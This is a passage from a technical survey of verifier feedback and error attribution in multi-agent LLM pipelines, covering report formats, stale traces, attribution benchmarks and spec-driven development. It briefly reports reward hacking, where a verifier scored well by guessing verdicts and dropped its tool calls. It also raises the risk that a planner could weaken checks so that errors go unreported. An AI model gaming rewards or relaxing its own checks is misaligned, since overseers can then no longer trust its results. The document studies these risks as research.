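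The evidence for a number can be short. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks financial claims against company filings. When it rejects a claim, it can identify the filed values, the arithmetic that connects them and the limit that the claim broke. In the building-cost example, the page and table row let the planner confirm the figure of 48 million before it changes an outline that five sections depend on.

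The strongest evidence that a program is wrong is usually an input that makes it fail. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a verifier called Arbiter to return a verdict, a written diagnosis and a short script that produces such an input. They first rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could score well by guessing, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. They then gave most of the reward for an input that broke the program. Training on that reward raised the share of wrong programs for which Arbiter found such an input from 40.6% to 62.7%.

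Deng and colleagues also used Arbiter's reports to help another model solve problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model's expected score was about 385 points, compared with 335 when it had only the official judge's feedback, which gives no failing input or explanation. Both versions had the same limit on official submissions, but Arbiter could also assess a program without using one up, so the more detailed feedback may account for only part of the difference. A failing input proves that the program is wrong, but the written diagnosis may still be mistaken.

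İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the effect of evidence from the effect of having more text in the prompt. The experiment used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 pairs of a model and a programming task it had already failed eight times. Each model then got four new attempts under each of five conditions. The evidence was a list of up to six failed tests with their inputs and expected outputs. A placebo condition replaced these with the same number of generic reminders.

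| What the prompt added to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic reminders | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Including the failed tests alongside the failed program clearly helped, and the placebo result suggests that the tests' content was responsible. But independent resampling, in which the model saw only the task, did equally well overall. Each approach solved 20 tasks that the other missed.

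Sending back the bare failed program gave the worst results, with or without generic reminders. In a follow-up, İşcan told the models that their solution had failed but didn't show it to them, and they solved 23 tasks. So the instruction to correct a failure probably wasn't what held them back. The cause could be the old code or the much longer prompt that came with it.

These results come from very small models on tasks that had already proved hard for them. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the advantage of real tests over generic reminders disappeared, and the reminders came out ahead by two. Still, sending a planner its old plan with only a request to do better is hard to justify. If the verifier has no evidence to add, asking for a fresh plan is a reasonable alternative.

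### Quoting only what the planner needs

A report has to identify the fault, but quoting the failed output can make a model repeat it. Gumaan (2026) measured this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each had to choose the next tool call, such as a search or a calendar entry, after one call had failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of writing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model saw it fail.

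Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and most of the effect remained. About 83% of it came from having the failed call in the prompt. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again from the original prompt made exact repeats even more frequent, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

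This is probably less of a problem for larger models with better reports. Ray and Goyal included the rejected plan in every retry, and their models still solved most games when given a list of alternatives. The building-cost report needs to include "84 million" so that the planner can find the figure, but not the full text of five sections that repeat it.

More evidence can also be less useful. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compared program repair using one execution trace (a record of what a program did as it ran) with repair using all the available traces. The models repaired more tasks on every benchmark when they had only one trace, and their replies referred to the traces less often when the prompt contained all of them. When a fault appears in several places, a report can give one clear piece of evidence and list the other locations.

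### Recording which version the verifier checked

An accurate report can become wrong when the artefact it describes changes. Suppose the planner has already corrected the figure in the outline to 48 million when a delayed report arrives from a check of the old version. The planner might search for another figure to change, or undo the correction.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested how outdated execution traces affect programs that are already correct. For each of 27 programming tasks, they gave the model a correct program and a failure trace from an earlier, wrong version, presented as if it described the current one. They allowed the model to return the program unchanged. Each condition had 135 runs, five per task.

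With an outdated trace, Qwen2.5 14B broke 34 of the 135 correct programs, compared with four when the trace was current. The 7B version broke 12 with an outdated trace and five with a current one. In one cipher task, the correct program shifted each letter by four places, and the earlier version had shifted it by 12. The outdated trace led the 7B model to restore the shift of 12 in all five runs.

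The false information may explain only part of the damage. When the 14B model received neutral text of the same length instead, it broke 17 correct programs, and the difference from the outdated trace was not statistically clear after correction for multiple tests. Irrelevant text combined with a request to revise seems risky in itself. Current traces didn't always help with repair either. Starting from wrong programs, the 14B model fixed 120 of 135 with a current trace and 126 with no evidence, while the 7B model fixed 113 with a current trace and 97 with no evidence.

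Gao and colleagues propose attaching two hashes to every report, one identifying the program and the other the set of tests. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Before passing on the report, the system compares the program's hash with that of the current version. If they differ, it discards the report or reruns the check. In a replay of the experiment, this rule blocked all 34 harmful changes by the 14B model and all 12 by the 7B model.

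A version number can serve the same purpose if every edit changes it. The building-cost report needs separate version numbers for the outline and the sections, since either can change without the other.

The planner also needs a way to reply that no change is necessary. With current traces, the 7B model broke five correct programs, each time by replying only that the work was done. The system treated each reply as a new program, which failed. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest three explicit replies: keep the current version, apply a patch, or escalate the problem.

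### Avoiding vague reports and checking for ignored ones

Many checks in a writing pipeline depend on a model's judgement, which makes a clear report harder to write. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* using TikZ, a language for drawing with code. Models received 100 requests to change existing drawings. After each attempt, a verifier compared the result with the request and returned a score and written feedback, for up to five rounds. People rated the drawings separately.

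Reux and colleagues analysed 138 revision steps by hand. Wrong feedback usually described something that wasn't in the image or was based on a misunderstanding of the request. Correct feedback could also fail when it was vague, gave no direction for the correction, left out a necessary change, or criticised the drawing without referring back to the original request. Feedback that led to a perfect result had few or none of these faults.

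For the building cost, the report "The financial information is inconsistent" would be correct but vague. "Change 84 million to 48 million in section 3" is precise, but it leaves the outline and four other sections wrong.

The benefit of detailed feedback depended on the model that received it. Qwen3-VL 30B produced 20 to 24 perfect drawings on its first attempts. It reached 33 to 36 with detailed feedback from Gemini 3 Flash, but only 28 to 30 with cruder feedback, such as a fixed sentence asking it to apply the change. Gemini started at about 75 and gained little from detailed feedback. The fixed sentence lowered its score, presumably by sometimes leading it to change drawings that were already right.

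*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) made a similar comparison for translating written requirements into formal logic. Replacing specific feedback with a message that the answer was wrong lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points across four models. Both versions allowed retries, so retries alone can't explain the gain from specific feedback.

Models also ignored feedback that was correct. In the TikZ study, Qwen sometimes did no more than reformat the code, add comments or move the whole picture. In one case in *Seq@K* (2026), a model received feedback that it should have declined an off-topic question about painting and AI. Each revision still answered the question, changing only the side job it recommended for a painter.

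A planner's statement that it has corrected the outline is weak evidence that it has, so the verifier should repeat the failed check on the new version. This is easy when the error report gives a location and an expected value, because a program can look for that value, such as 48 million, in the right line of the outline.

### Using the same fields for every verifier

A pipeline with several verifiers needs a common report format, or the planner has to interpret a different kind of message from each one. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed such a format for FORGE, a system that generates Java programs for robot controllers and checks them with three formal verification tools. These tools mathematically prove properties such as the absence of deadlock, a state in which the controller can no longer do anything.

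Each FORGE report has a status, a one-line summary, a list of issues and a recommended next step. Every issue has a type, a title, an excerpt of the tool's original output, a repair instruction and a link to the relevant lines of Java. The system writes the report both as readable text and as JSON. It also counts how many times it has generated the program, so people can follow the corrections from one version to the next.

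One controller had a final mode with no further action. Two of the tools accepted it, but the third couldn't prove that the controller never deadlocks and returned an unproved mathematical statement about the final mode. FORGE traced this statement to the relevant block of Java and asked the model to add a waiting step that keeps the controller in the same mode. The proof then succeeded. A planner would have had little chance of finding that correction from the mathematical output alone, but an excerpt of that output is still useful if the proposed repair is wrong.

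FORGE also records which requirement each part of the program implements, so a report can refer to a requirement as well as a line of code. In a writing pipeline, the equivalent would be a record of which line in the outline each passage follows. A report would then trace all five wrong costs to line 14.

Across three case studies, all 15 full runs passed every check within three rounds, whereas none of 30 separate first drafts did. Wei and colleagues then hid the results of the formal verification tools and left only the earlier checks, such as whether the Java compiled. All 15 runs in this version ended with a program that failed at least one formal check. The loop therefore needed those results, but we can't tell how much the report format helped, because the restricted version stopped as soon as the earlier checks passed and so lost both the reports and the extra rounds they would have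 started. Comparing the reports with the tools' raw output would test the format more directly.

FORGE's format has no separate field for how far a fault has spread. *SymDiag* (2026), a system that checks written reasoning, records this as the error's scope. A local mistake leads to a small edit of one step, while a mistake that affects later steps leads to a rewrite from the first faulty step onwards. The building-cost report could use the same field to list the five sections that depend on line 14 and the three that don't, so that a correction to the outline leaves those three unchanged.

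## Finding the stage that caused the error

A verifier that reads only the finished sections of a report can identify where an error appears, but the system still has to work out which stage caused it, a step called error attribution.

The stage where an error appears is often not the stage that caused it, because agents tend to accept what they receive. The wrong building cost appeared in five sections but began in the outline. An error can also begin after a correct result. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Rerunning the program would not have helped, since its output was right.

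Attributing an error to the wrong stage can waste more than one call. If the system attributes an error in the building cost to the executor of section 3 and corrects only that section, a later check against the outline could restore the wrong figure. If the system attributes an executor's error to the planner, the planner may change a sound outline, and every section that depends on the change needs rechecking.

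### Separating local, upstream and structural errors

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that builds a team of agents for each task and corrects errors according to their cause. Its planner divides the task among the agents and gives each one a contract listing its inputs and required outputs, along with checks for those outputs. When an output fails a check, the system classifies the error as one of three types.

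| Type of error | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The agent had correct inputs but produced a wrong output | Retry the agent with the verifier's feedback |
| Upstream | An earlier agent supplied a faulty input | Rerun the earlier agent, then retry the one that failed |
| Structural | The planner divided the task badly | Rebuild the affected part of the plan |

In Xu and Tai's example, the agents have to write a function that returns "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One agent turns the description into a specification, another chooses an algorithm, a third writes the code and a fourth checks it. Suppose the code tests whether the distance is less than or equal to the threshold, instead of strictly less than it. If the specification left out the strict inequality, the error is upstream and the specification agent runs again.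 If the specification included it and the coding agent didn't follow it, the error is local and the coding agent retries.

The faulty program is identical in both cases. The system can tell the cases apart only from the specification passed between the agents, so a pipeline has to keep its intermediate artefacts to attribute errors.

Meta-Agent also routes errors while it is still building the agents. It regenerates an agent's code if the code departs from its specification, searches again if knowledge is missing, and makes a new plan if a contract is faulty. One published trace shows how this can get stuck. An agent meant only to classify mathematics problems had a prompt telling it to solve them. The verifier rejected three versions in a row for departing from the specification, and the third still contained instructions to solve the problem. Xu and Tai present this as evidence that the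 verifier keeps catching the fault. It also suggests that the system needs a limit after which it stops treating an error as local.

With GPT-4o mini as the model, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7% across six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and reading. AFlow, an earlier system that designs agent workflows automatically, averaged 80.3%. Meta-Agent led on five of the six, with its largest lead (13.4 points) on competition mathematics. These scores are from single runs.

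It's unclear how much sorting errors into three types helped. Xu and Tai removed parts of the construction phase one at a time and measured the effect on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting or arithmetic. Removing verification lowered the score most, by 7.1 points. But a system without verification has no error reports to route, so this result doesn't show whether choosing a correction by type works better than always retrying the agent that failed. They also don't report how often the system chose the right type.

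### Measuring how often attribution is right

Most studies of attribution use Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It consists of logs from failed multi-agent runs, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

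The benchmark has two parts, one with logs from a multi-agent system that people designed and one with logs from teams that an algorithm assembled. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first published methods found the step that caused the error in 25.5% of the logs in one part and 8.8% in the other.

Later methods add more structure to the search. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which uses the log to reconstruct which earlier outputs each step used. A model then writes acceptance criteria for each subtask, and CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks that fail them. If a step had valid inputs and a wrong output, CHIEF attributes the error to that step. Otherwise, it traces the data back to the point where a valid input first became a wrong result. It ignores errors that a later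 step corrected.

CHIEF also has a useful rule for loops between a planner and an executor. If the planner keeps giving essentially the same instruction despite repeated error messages, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. If the planner tries sensible alternatives and the executor still fails, CHIEF attributes it to the executor.

BLADE, from Guo and colleagues, also reconstructs the dependencies, but then checks whether each agent used its sources faithfully. In the example of the presidents' birthplaces, it would compare the program's output with the next agent's reading of it. In tests on four sets of logs, using the dependencies alone changed step accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 points compared with reading the whole log at once. Checking how agents used their sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set.

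In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the log, and a small trained network uses the model's internal activations to rank the steps by how likely each is to have caused the error. The table shows the percentage of Who&When logs in which each method chose the labelled step.

| Method | Teams assembled by an algorithm | System designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 5.8 |
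| GPT-5.6 Luna reading the whole log | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| CHIEF, original result | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, rerun by Jin and colleagues | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| BLADE | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The two results for CHIEF differ by as much as 12 points, so smaller differences between methods from different studies mean little. The benchmark is also small. On the hand-designed system, BLADE found the right step in 18 of 58 logs, while the same underlying model found it in 14 by reading the whole log.

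The best methods still choose the wrong step in about two-thirds of the logs from that system. They do better at naming the agent, with CHIEF reaching 77.6% accuracy. This is encouraging because a router needs to know which agent should receive the report, but the right agent can still receive a report about the wrong mistake. In one test from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of these logs but the right step in only 6.9%.

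Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers inserted the errors. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other logs from the same benchmark. Random choice alone scores 25.7%, and an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one. Still, a team that runs the same pipeline every day could label some of its own failures and train on them, which might bring its accuracy closer to 91.4% than to the Who&When scores.

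Finding a mistake is also easier than finding the one that caused the failure. When BLADE reported that an agent in a Who&When log had misused a source, that step was the decisive error in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% for steps without that finding.

Another group of methods limits what the model has to consider. AgentRx, which Guo and colleagues mention briefly, checks a run for violations of task and tool constraints. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes constraint-guided attribution as following an explicit diagnostic procedure instead of asking a model to infer the cause from the whole log. Removing irrelevant material from the log can also help. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this raised an existing method's step accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50.0%.

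### Allowing for more than one cause

Some apparent mistakes in attribution come from uncertain labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had tried several plans in the same run, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the review found no clear error at the labelled step.

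Five of the uncertain logs involved poor coordination between agents. In one, the planner told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both made a mistake, so attributing the error to only one of them is somewhat arbitrary.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this uncertainty with MP-Bench, a benchmark in which experts can give several valid attributions for one failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that the position of the labelled step can reveal the answer, and recommends comparing every method with a guess based on position alone.

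A feedback loop has a more practical measure of success, which is whether a change at the suspected stage removes the error.

### Changing the suspected cause and rerunning

Ma and colleagues built their system, DoVer, around this test. DoVer splits a failed run into trials, each of which starts with a new plan. For each trial, a model names a suspected step and agent, then writes a specific change, such as a clearer instruction to an executor or a revised plan. DoVer restores the state from just before the suspected step, applies the change and continues the run.

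DoVer runs each test three times. If at least two runs complete the task, the suspicion counts as validated. If the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little or no progress, it counts as refuted. If there is clear progress but fewer than two runs complete the task, it counts as partly validated. The remaining tests are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the change.

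Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on failed runs from AssistantBench and GAIA, which contain research tasks for agents, and from GSMPlus, a set of math problems. Both the agents and the debugging used GPT-4o. All figures are percentages except the number of changes.

| Tasks | Changes tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
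| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0 | – | – | – | – |

One of the model's refuted hypotheses, for a task about the arrival time of a train in Florida, was that the browsing agent had been unable to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file. The agent did, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, so the hypothesis was wrong, and without the rerun the system could have kept trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

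In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. Changing the plan or the instructions would not have given it a tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues then added one and improved PDF handling. With those changes, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

Ma and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs from the Who&When set. One revised the final answer after a critique, as in Self-Refine, and the other gave the agents the critique and one extra round, as in CRITIC. Neither recovered any of the runs. This supports correcting an error near its source, but DoVer also had more attempts, since it tested about four changes per failed run and repeated each test three times.

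A successful rerun after changing the suspected step doesn't prove that the step caused the error. The rerun may succeed by chance, or the change may work around the original mistake. Repeating the test reduces the risk of being misled by chance. A stronger test would also rerun the system from the same point without the change and compare the success rates.

DoVer depends on saved checkpoints because a message log alone isn't enough to restore an agent's state. Ma and colleagues say that AgentDebug, another method from 2025, uses a similar approach but puts less emphasis on multi-agent systems.

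### Testing the stages in order

*STAR* (2026) applies the same idea to a pipeline that diagnoses faults in online services made up of many small programs. The pipeline has fixed stages, in which it collects evidence, lists possible causes, analyses them and then writes a decision.

STAR audits the artefacts from all four stages and gives the run a score. If the score is slightly too low, it patches the stage with the most serious problem and reruns the later stages. If the score is much too low, an early error has probably affected everything after it, so STAR tests the stages one by one. For each stage, a model proposes several patches, and STAR applies each one, reruns the later stages and audits the result.

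It then selects a stage s* using this rule:

s* = min { s : maxₖ [S(s, k) − S₀] ≥ δ }

Here, S₀ is the original audit score, S(s, k) is the score after applying patch k at stage s and rerunning the later stages, and δ is the smallest improvement that counts. STAR chooses the earliest stage where at least one patch improves the score by δ or more. Choosing the stage with the largest improvement instead could favour a patch that makes the final decision look consistent while leaving faulty evidence in place.

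However, the rule may place the error at too early a stage. Patching the first stage means rerunning the three later stages, and one of them may do better by chance. Here too, rerunning the later stages without a patch would show how much of the gain came from rerunning alone.

STAR can also return directly to the first stage. If the analysis can't produce an explanation that fits the evidence and the known connections between services, STAR collects new evidence instead of running another analysis.

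On a public set of deliberately caused faults, STAR raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 37.2% to 56.2% for one agent system and from 23.8% to 48.7% for a simpler one. Both systems used GPT-5. Without the test that patches and reruns each stage, STAR identified the faulty stage about eight percentage points less often, and correct diagnoses fell by 3.4 to 6.4 points across two datasets and both systems. This gives a rough idea of how much diagnosis depends on finding the right stage, although removing the test also removed the comparison between patches.

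The figures for stage accuracy are less certain than those for the diagnoses. GPT-5.2 judged whether STAR had chosen the right stage, with access to STAR's answer.

In a separate experiment on the same public data, STAR corrected about 93% of the stronger system's wrong diagnoses within three rounds. That repair rate would bring overall accuracy to about 95%, far above the measured 56.2%. The discrepancy may be because this experiment continued until the diagnosis was correct, which requires the answer key. In normal use, STAR stops when its own audit score is high enough.

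### Checking whether the task or the criterion is at fault

A correct artefact can also fail because the check is wrong, as some correct programs did under VeriMAP's checks. A system that considers only its agents as possible causes will then look for a mistake in correct work.

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the task and the marking criteria among the possible causes of an error. The system creates office tasks for training agents, each with a written request, a set of files and a rubric, which lists the criteria. An agent that had no part in writing the task attempts it, and a model marks the result against each criterion. The system then attributes the marks lost on each criterion to the agent, the task, the rubric or a combination of them.

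The same three causes could apply to the building-cost report. If the source figure is 48 million and the executor writes 84 million despite correct instructions, the agent is at fault. If the task requires the cost per square metre but no file includes the floor area, the task is at fault. If the rubric accepts only "48.0 million" and the section has "48 million", the rubric is too strict.

WorkGenesis repairs faults in the task and the rubric, then has an agent attempt the revised task. It records the agent's failures but doesn't try to correct them, because it is meant to produce a sound task. If the same criterion still has a task or rubric fault after three rounds, WorkGenesis discards the task and starts again. It never changes the real documents the task is based on, so a repair can't alter the facts to fit the rubric.

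Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 of these tasks, which raised its score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks, from 13.4% to 25.2%. That gain reflects the whole method and doesn't show how often the attributions were right.

A working pipeline has less freedom to rewrite the task, since the request belongs to the user. Relaxing a criterion should also be harder for the planner than correcting an artefact, because otherwise it could stop every error from being reported by weakening the check. One safeguard is to require the planner to quote a passage from the request or the source document that contradicts the criterion before changing it.

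### A procedure for tracing an error

A builder can combine these methods in the following order, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Confirm that the check is right.** Compare the criterion with the user's request and the source document. If a model made the judgement, run the check again in case the failure was a chance mistake. If the criterion is wrong, correct it and leave the artefact alone.

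2. **Check the inputs of the failed stage.** If the inputs are right and the output is wrong, send the report to that stage. If section 3 has the wrong building cost and its instructions contain the same figure, look further upstream.

3. **Walk back along the dependencies.** At each stage, compare the inputs with the output until you find a stage that turned correct inputs into a wrong output. When several artefacts share an error, start with an input that they have in common and the correct artefacts lack. The five faulty sections all use line 14 of the outline, and the other three don't.

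4. **Test the suspected cause.** A figure that differs from the source needs no further test. For a less certain cause, such as an unclear instruction, make the smallest change that should remove the error, rerun one affected stage and repeat the failed check. If the result varies between runs, include some reruns without the change. Keep a short list of suspects in case the test fails. On one set of 85 logs, ReCast's first choice was right in 36% of cases, but the right step was among its first five choices in 78%.

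5. **Escalate if the cause stays unclear.** If repeated corrections at one stage fail, or no single stage explains the error, send the planner the relevant artefacts and the results of the tests so that it can revise the affected part of the plan. If a tool or a necessary document is missing, or the request contradicts itself, ask a person to resolve it.

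## Deciding where to correct: the arguments for the plan and for the text

Once the wrong building cost is traced to line 14 of the outline, the system could correct it in three ways. It could patch the five sections and leave the outline alone, since the user will read only the sections. It could correct the outline and regenerate the sections that use the figure. Or it could correct the outline and patch the figure wherever a section repeats it. Software developers similarly disagree about whether to fix a bug in the specification or in the code.

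### The arguments on each side

The main reason to correct the plan is that executors copy its mistakes. If the system patches only the sections, the verifier has to find every copy, and some are hard to recognise. For example, section 6 may give a cost per square metre calculated from the incorrect figure of 84 million without mentioning that figure. The main argument for patching is that it uses fewer tokens, since replacing a number takes a few dozen while a new section can take a thousand.

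Patching only the text also leaves it inconsistent with the plan. DZone's *Spec Driven Development* describes how this happens in software when an agent runs into an undocumented constraint and fixes the code but not the specification. Some teams reportedly see their specifications drift from the code within days.

That disagreement matters only if someone uses the plan again. If the report is finished and nobody will need the plan, correcting it has little value. A local patch also keeps text that has already passed its checks, whereas a regenerated section has to be checked from the beginning.

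If an executor uses the outline again, the error can return. For example, if the user later asks for a longer section 5, the executor reads line 14 of the outline, writes 84 million and undoes the patch. However, regenerating the text has a similar risk, because the model can change parts that were right.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage repeated rewriting does. They gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging the files. A perfect model would recover the original document. After 20 edits, three of the leading models at the time had lost about 25% of the content on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 after two edits and 80.9 after 20.

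The models in that experiment returned whole files. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, which could have allowed smaller edits, but scores fell by another six points on average. The models wrote files more often than they ran code, so this is weak evidence about careful patching. An executor that regenerates a section from an outline is also doing a different task from a model that transforms a finished document. Still, the results are a good reason to leave correct passages alone.

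Some requirements can be met only by changing the plan. Suppose the user wants at most 4,000 words, and the outline calls for eight sections of at least 600 words each. The sections then total at least 4,800 words, and no executor can fix this by editing its own section. A loop that only patches sections could cycle between a report that is too long and sections that are too short.

The argument for correcting the text is that the system may be wrong about the cause of an error, as attribution methods often were on Who&When, and a mistaken change to the outline can do more damage than a mistaken patch to one section.

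### Comparing the options for the building cost

A rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows how these arguments compare. It assumes that the verifier flags each of the five wrong sections with probability 0.8, that each regenerated section has a 0.05 chance of a new error, and that these events are independent. It also assumes that every patch works. A patch takes 40 tokens, an outline revision 500, and a new section 1,000. The calculation leaves out the tokens used for checking.

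| Correction | Chance that all five sections are right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only the flagged sections | 0.8⁵, or about 0.33 | 200 if all five are flagged |
| Revise the outline and regenerate the five sections | 0.95⁵, or about 0.77 | 5,500 |
| Revise the outline and patch every recorded use | Close to 1 if the record is complete | 700 |

Patching only what the verifier flags takes little work, but it fails two times out of three because the verifier has to find all five copies of the error and misses each one 20% of the time. Correcting the outline requires only one flag to start the search for the cause, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

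The third option looks best, but it depends on a dependency record, which lists the passages that use each line of the plan. If the record omits each use with probability 0.1, the chance of correcting all five passages falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is worse than regeneration. Using the record and the verifier's flags together would raise the chance to about 0.90, if they don't tend to miss the same passages.

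Regeneration requires some of the same information. Without a record, the system may be unable to identify the five sections to regenerate. Regenerating all eight would use 8,500 tokens and lower the chance of no new errors to 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

A second check helps both approaches. If the verifier gets a second, independent chance to flag the sections it missed, patching clears all five with probability 0.96⁵, or about 0.82. If it also checks the regenerated sections and the system patches the errors it finds, regeneration does so with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Both figures are probably too high, because a model that missed an error once may well miss it again.

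For this error, an ordinary program can find every exact copy of "84 million", but it would miss "eighty-four million" and any result calculated from the figure. A sensible fix would therefore correct the outline, patch the recorded uses and exact copies, and then check the passages that draw conclusions from the cost.

### When only one section is wrong

Correcting the text is better if the outline has the correct figure, 48 million, and only the executor of section 3 wrote 84 million. Once the verifier has flagged the section, a 40-token patch corrects it. Regenerating the section takes 1,000 tokens and has a 5% chance of adding a new error.

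Returning to the planner would be even worse. The outline has no error to correct, and regenerating all five sections that use the figure could introduce errors into the four that are already correct. It would again use 5,500 tokens, with a 0.77 chance that all five sections end up correct.

Sometimes it is unclear which of these cases applies. Let p be the probability that the outline is at fault. Patching the flagged sections then succeeds with probability 0.33p + (1 − p), while revising the outline and regenerating succeeds with probability 0.77 in either case. The two are equal when p is about 0.34, so if accuracy matters much more than the extra work, revising the outline can be worthwhile even when the outline is probably right. Here, though, comparing line 14 with the source document removes the uncertainty and takes less work than either correction.

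### What a local edit can leave behind

A patch can make exactly the change requested in an error report and still leave the document wrong. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DOCOPS* with 210 editing tasks on spreadsheets, Word documents, slides and PDFs. For each task, a program checked whether the agent had made the requested change and left the other specified parts intact.

GPT-5.5 completed 72.5% of the tasks that required a single edit but 23.7% of those that drew on several documents. Both figures are averages across different sets of tools, including a very limited one with which it completed 13.8% of all tasks. The best combination of model and tools completed 67.1% of all tasks.

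Jiang and colleagues found several kinds of damage that are consistent with the argument against local patches. In one PDF, the agent edited individual pages successfully, but the finished document still contained old or misplaced parts. In a slide deck, a table looked correct after the edit, but the agent had not properly updated the underlying table object. The most common failure was accepting a plausible result without checking what it meant, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell where the task required a formula.

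Documents whose parts depend closely on one another were harder to edit. Agents did better on spreadsheets than on any other format when the task was a single edit, but on longer tasks within one document they succeeded on only 5.8% of spreadsheets, compared with 23.3% of PDFs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to formulas and cell references, which can spread one mistake through a spreadsheet.

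The longer tasks were also harder in other ways, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare editing with regenerating the documents. Their results therefore don't show that regeneration would have done better, but they do show what to check after a patch. If section 8 concludes that the building will exceed its budget of 60 million, correcting the cost from 84 million to 48 million leaves a false conclusion in the text. The dependency record should therefore list conclusions that rely on the cost as well as sentences that quote it.

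### Fixing the specification or the code

In spec-driven development, a developer writes a specification, and a coding agent turns it into a program. The specification has much the same role as the outline of a report. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguished three levels:

- **Spec-first:** the developer writes a specification before the code, but may discard it afterwards.
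- **Spec-anchored:** the developer keeps the specification and updates it as the program changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and a model generates all the code.

At the third level, every correction goes through the plan. Tessl, a tool that Böckeler tried, puts a do-not-edit comment at the top of its generated files. Microsoft's *Review the spec-driven development approach* similarly defines debugging as fixing the specifications and implementation plans that produce incorrect code.

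Chad Fowler goes further in *Regenerative Software*, arguing that AI has made code cheap enough to replace instead of maintain. In *The Phoenix Architecture*, he lists what must be kept when the code is deleted: a specification of its behaviour, tests that any new version must pass, the interfaces that other programs rely on, and a record of why the code was last regenerated. An outline alone would provide only the specification.

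Critics of this approach doubt that a specification can contain everything the code needs. Kent Beck, quoted in *Fragments* (2026), objected that writing the whole specification first assumes developers will learn nothing during implementation that would change it. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, answers this kind of objection by having developers revise the specification as they learn. On this view, the specification stays up to date because most changes start there. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has promoted Kiro, Amazon's tool for this way of working. He reports large gains in speed but gives no figures.

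Revising the specification doesn't help much when the fault is only in the code. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer used GitHub's Spec Kit to rebuild part of an app for recording go-kart races. The first version failed because the program never loaded the list of circuits for one form. The specification was already right, so the developer pasted the error message into a chat with the coding agent, which fixed the code.

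The developer's work with Spec Kit took 57 minutes of agent time and about five and a half hours of review, although two of those hours may have been unnecessary. With short prompts and direct corrections, it took eight minutes of agent time and 24 minutes of review and testing. This was one person rebuilding a familiar feature, which probably reduced the benefit of a detailed specification.

Böckeler had a similar experience with a small bug, which Kiro turned into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. When she used Tessl to generate code several times from the same specification, she got different code. Making the specification more precise reduced the differences but took more work.

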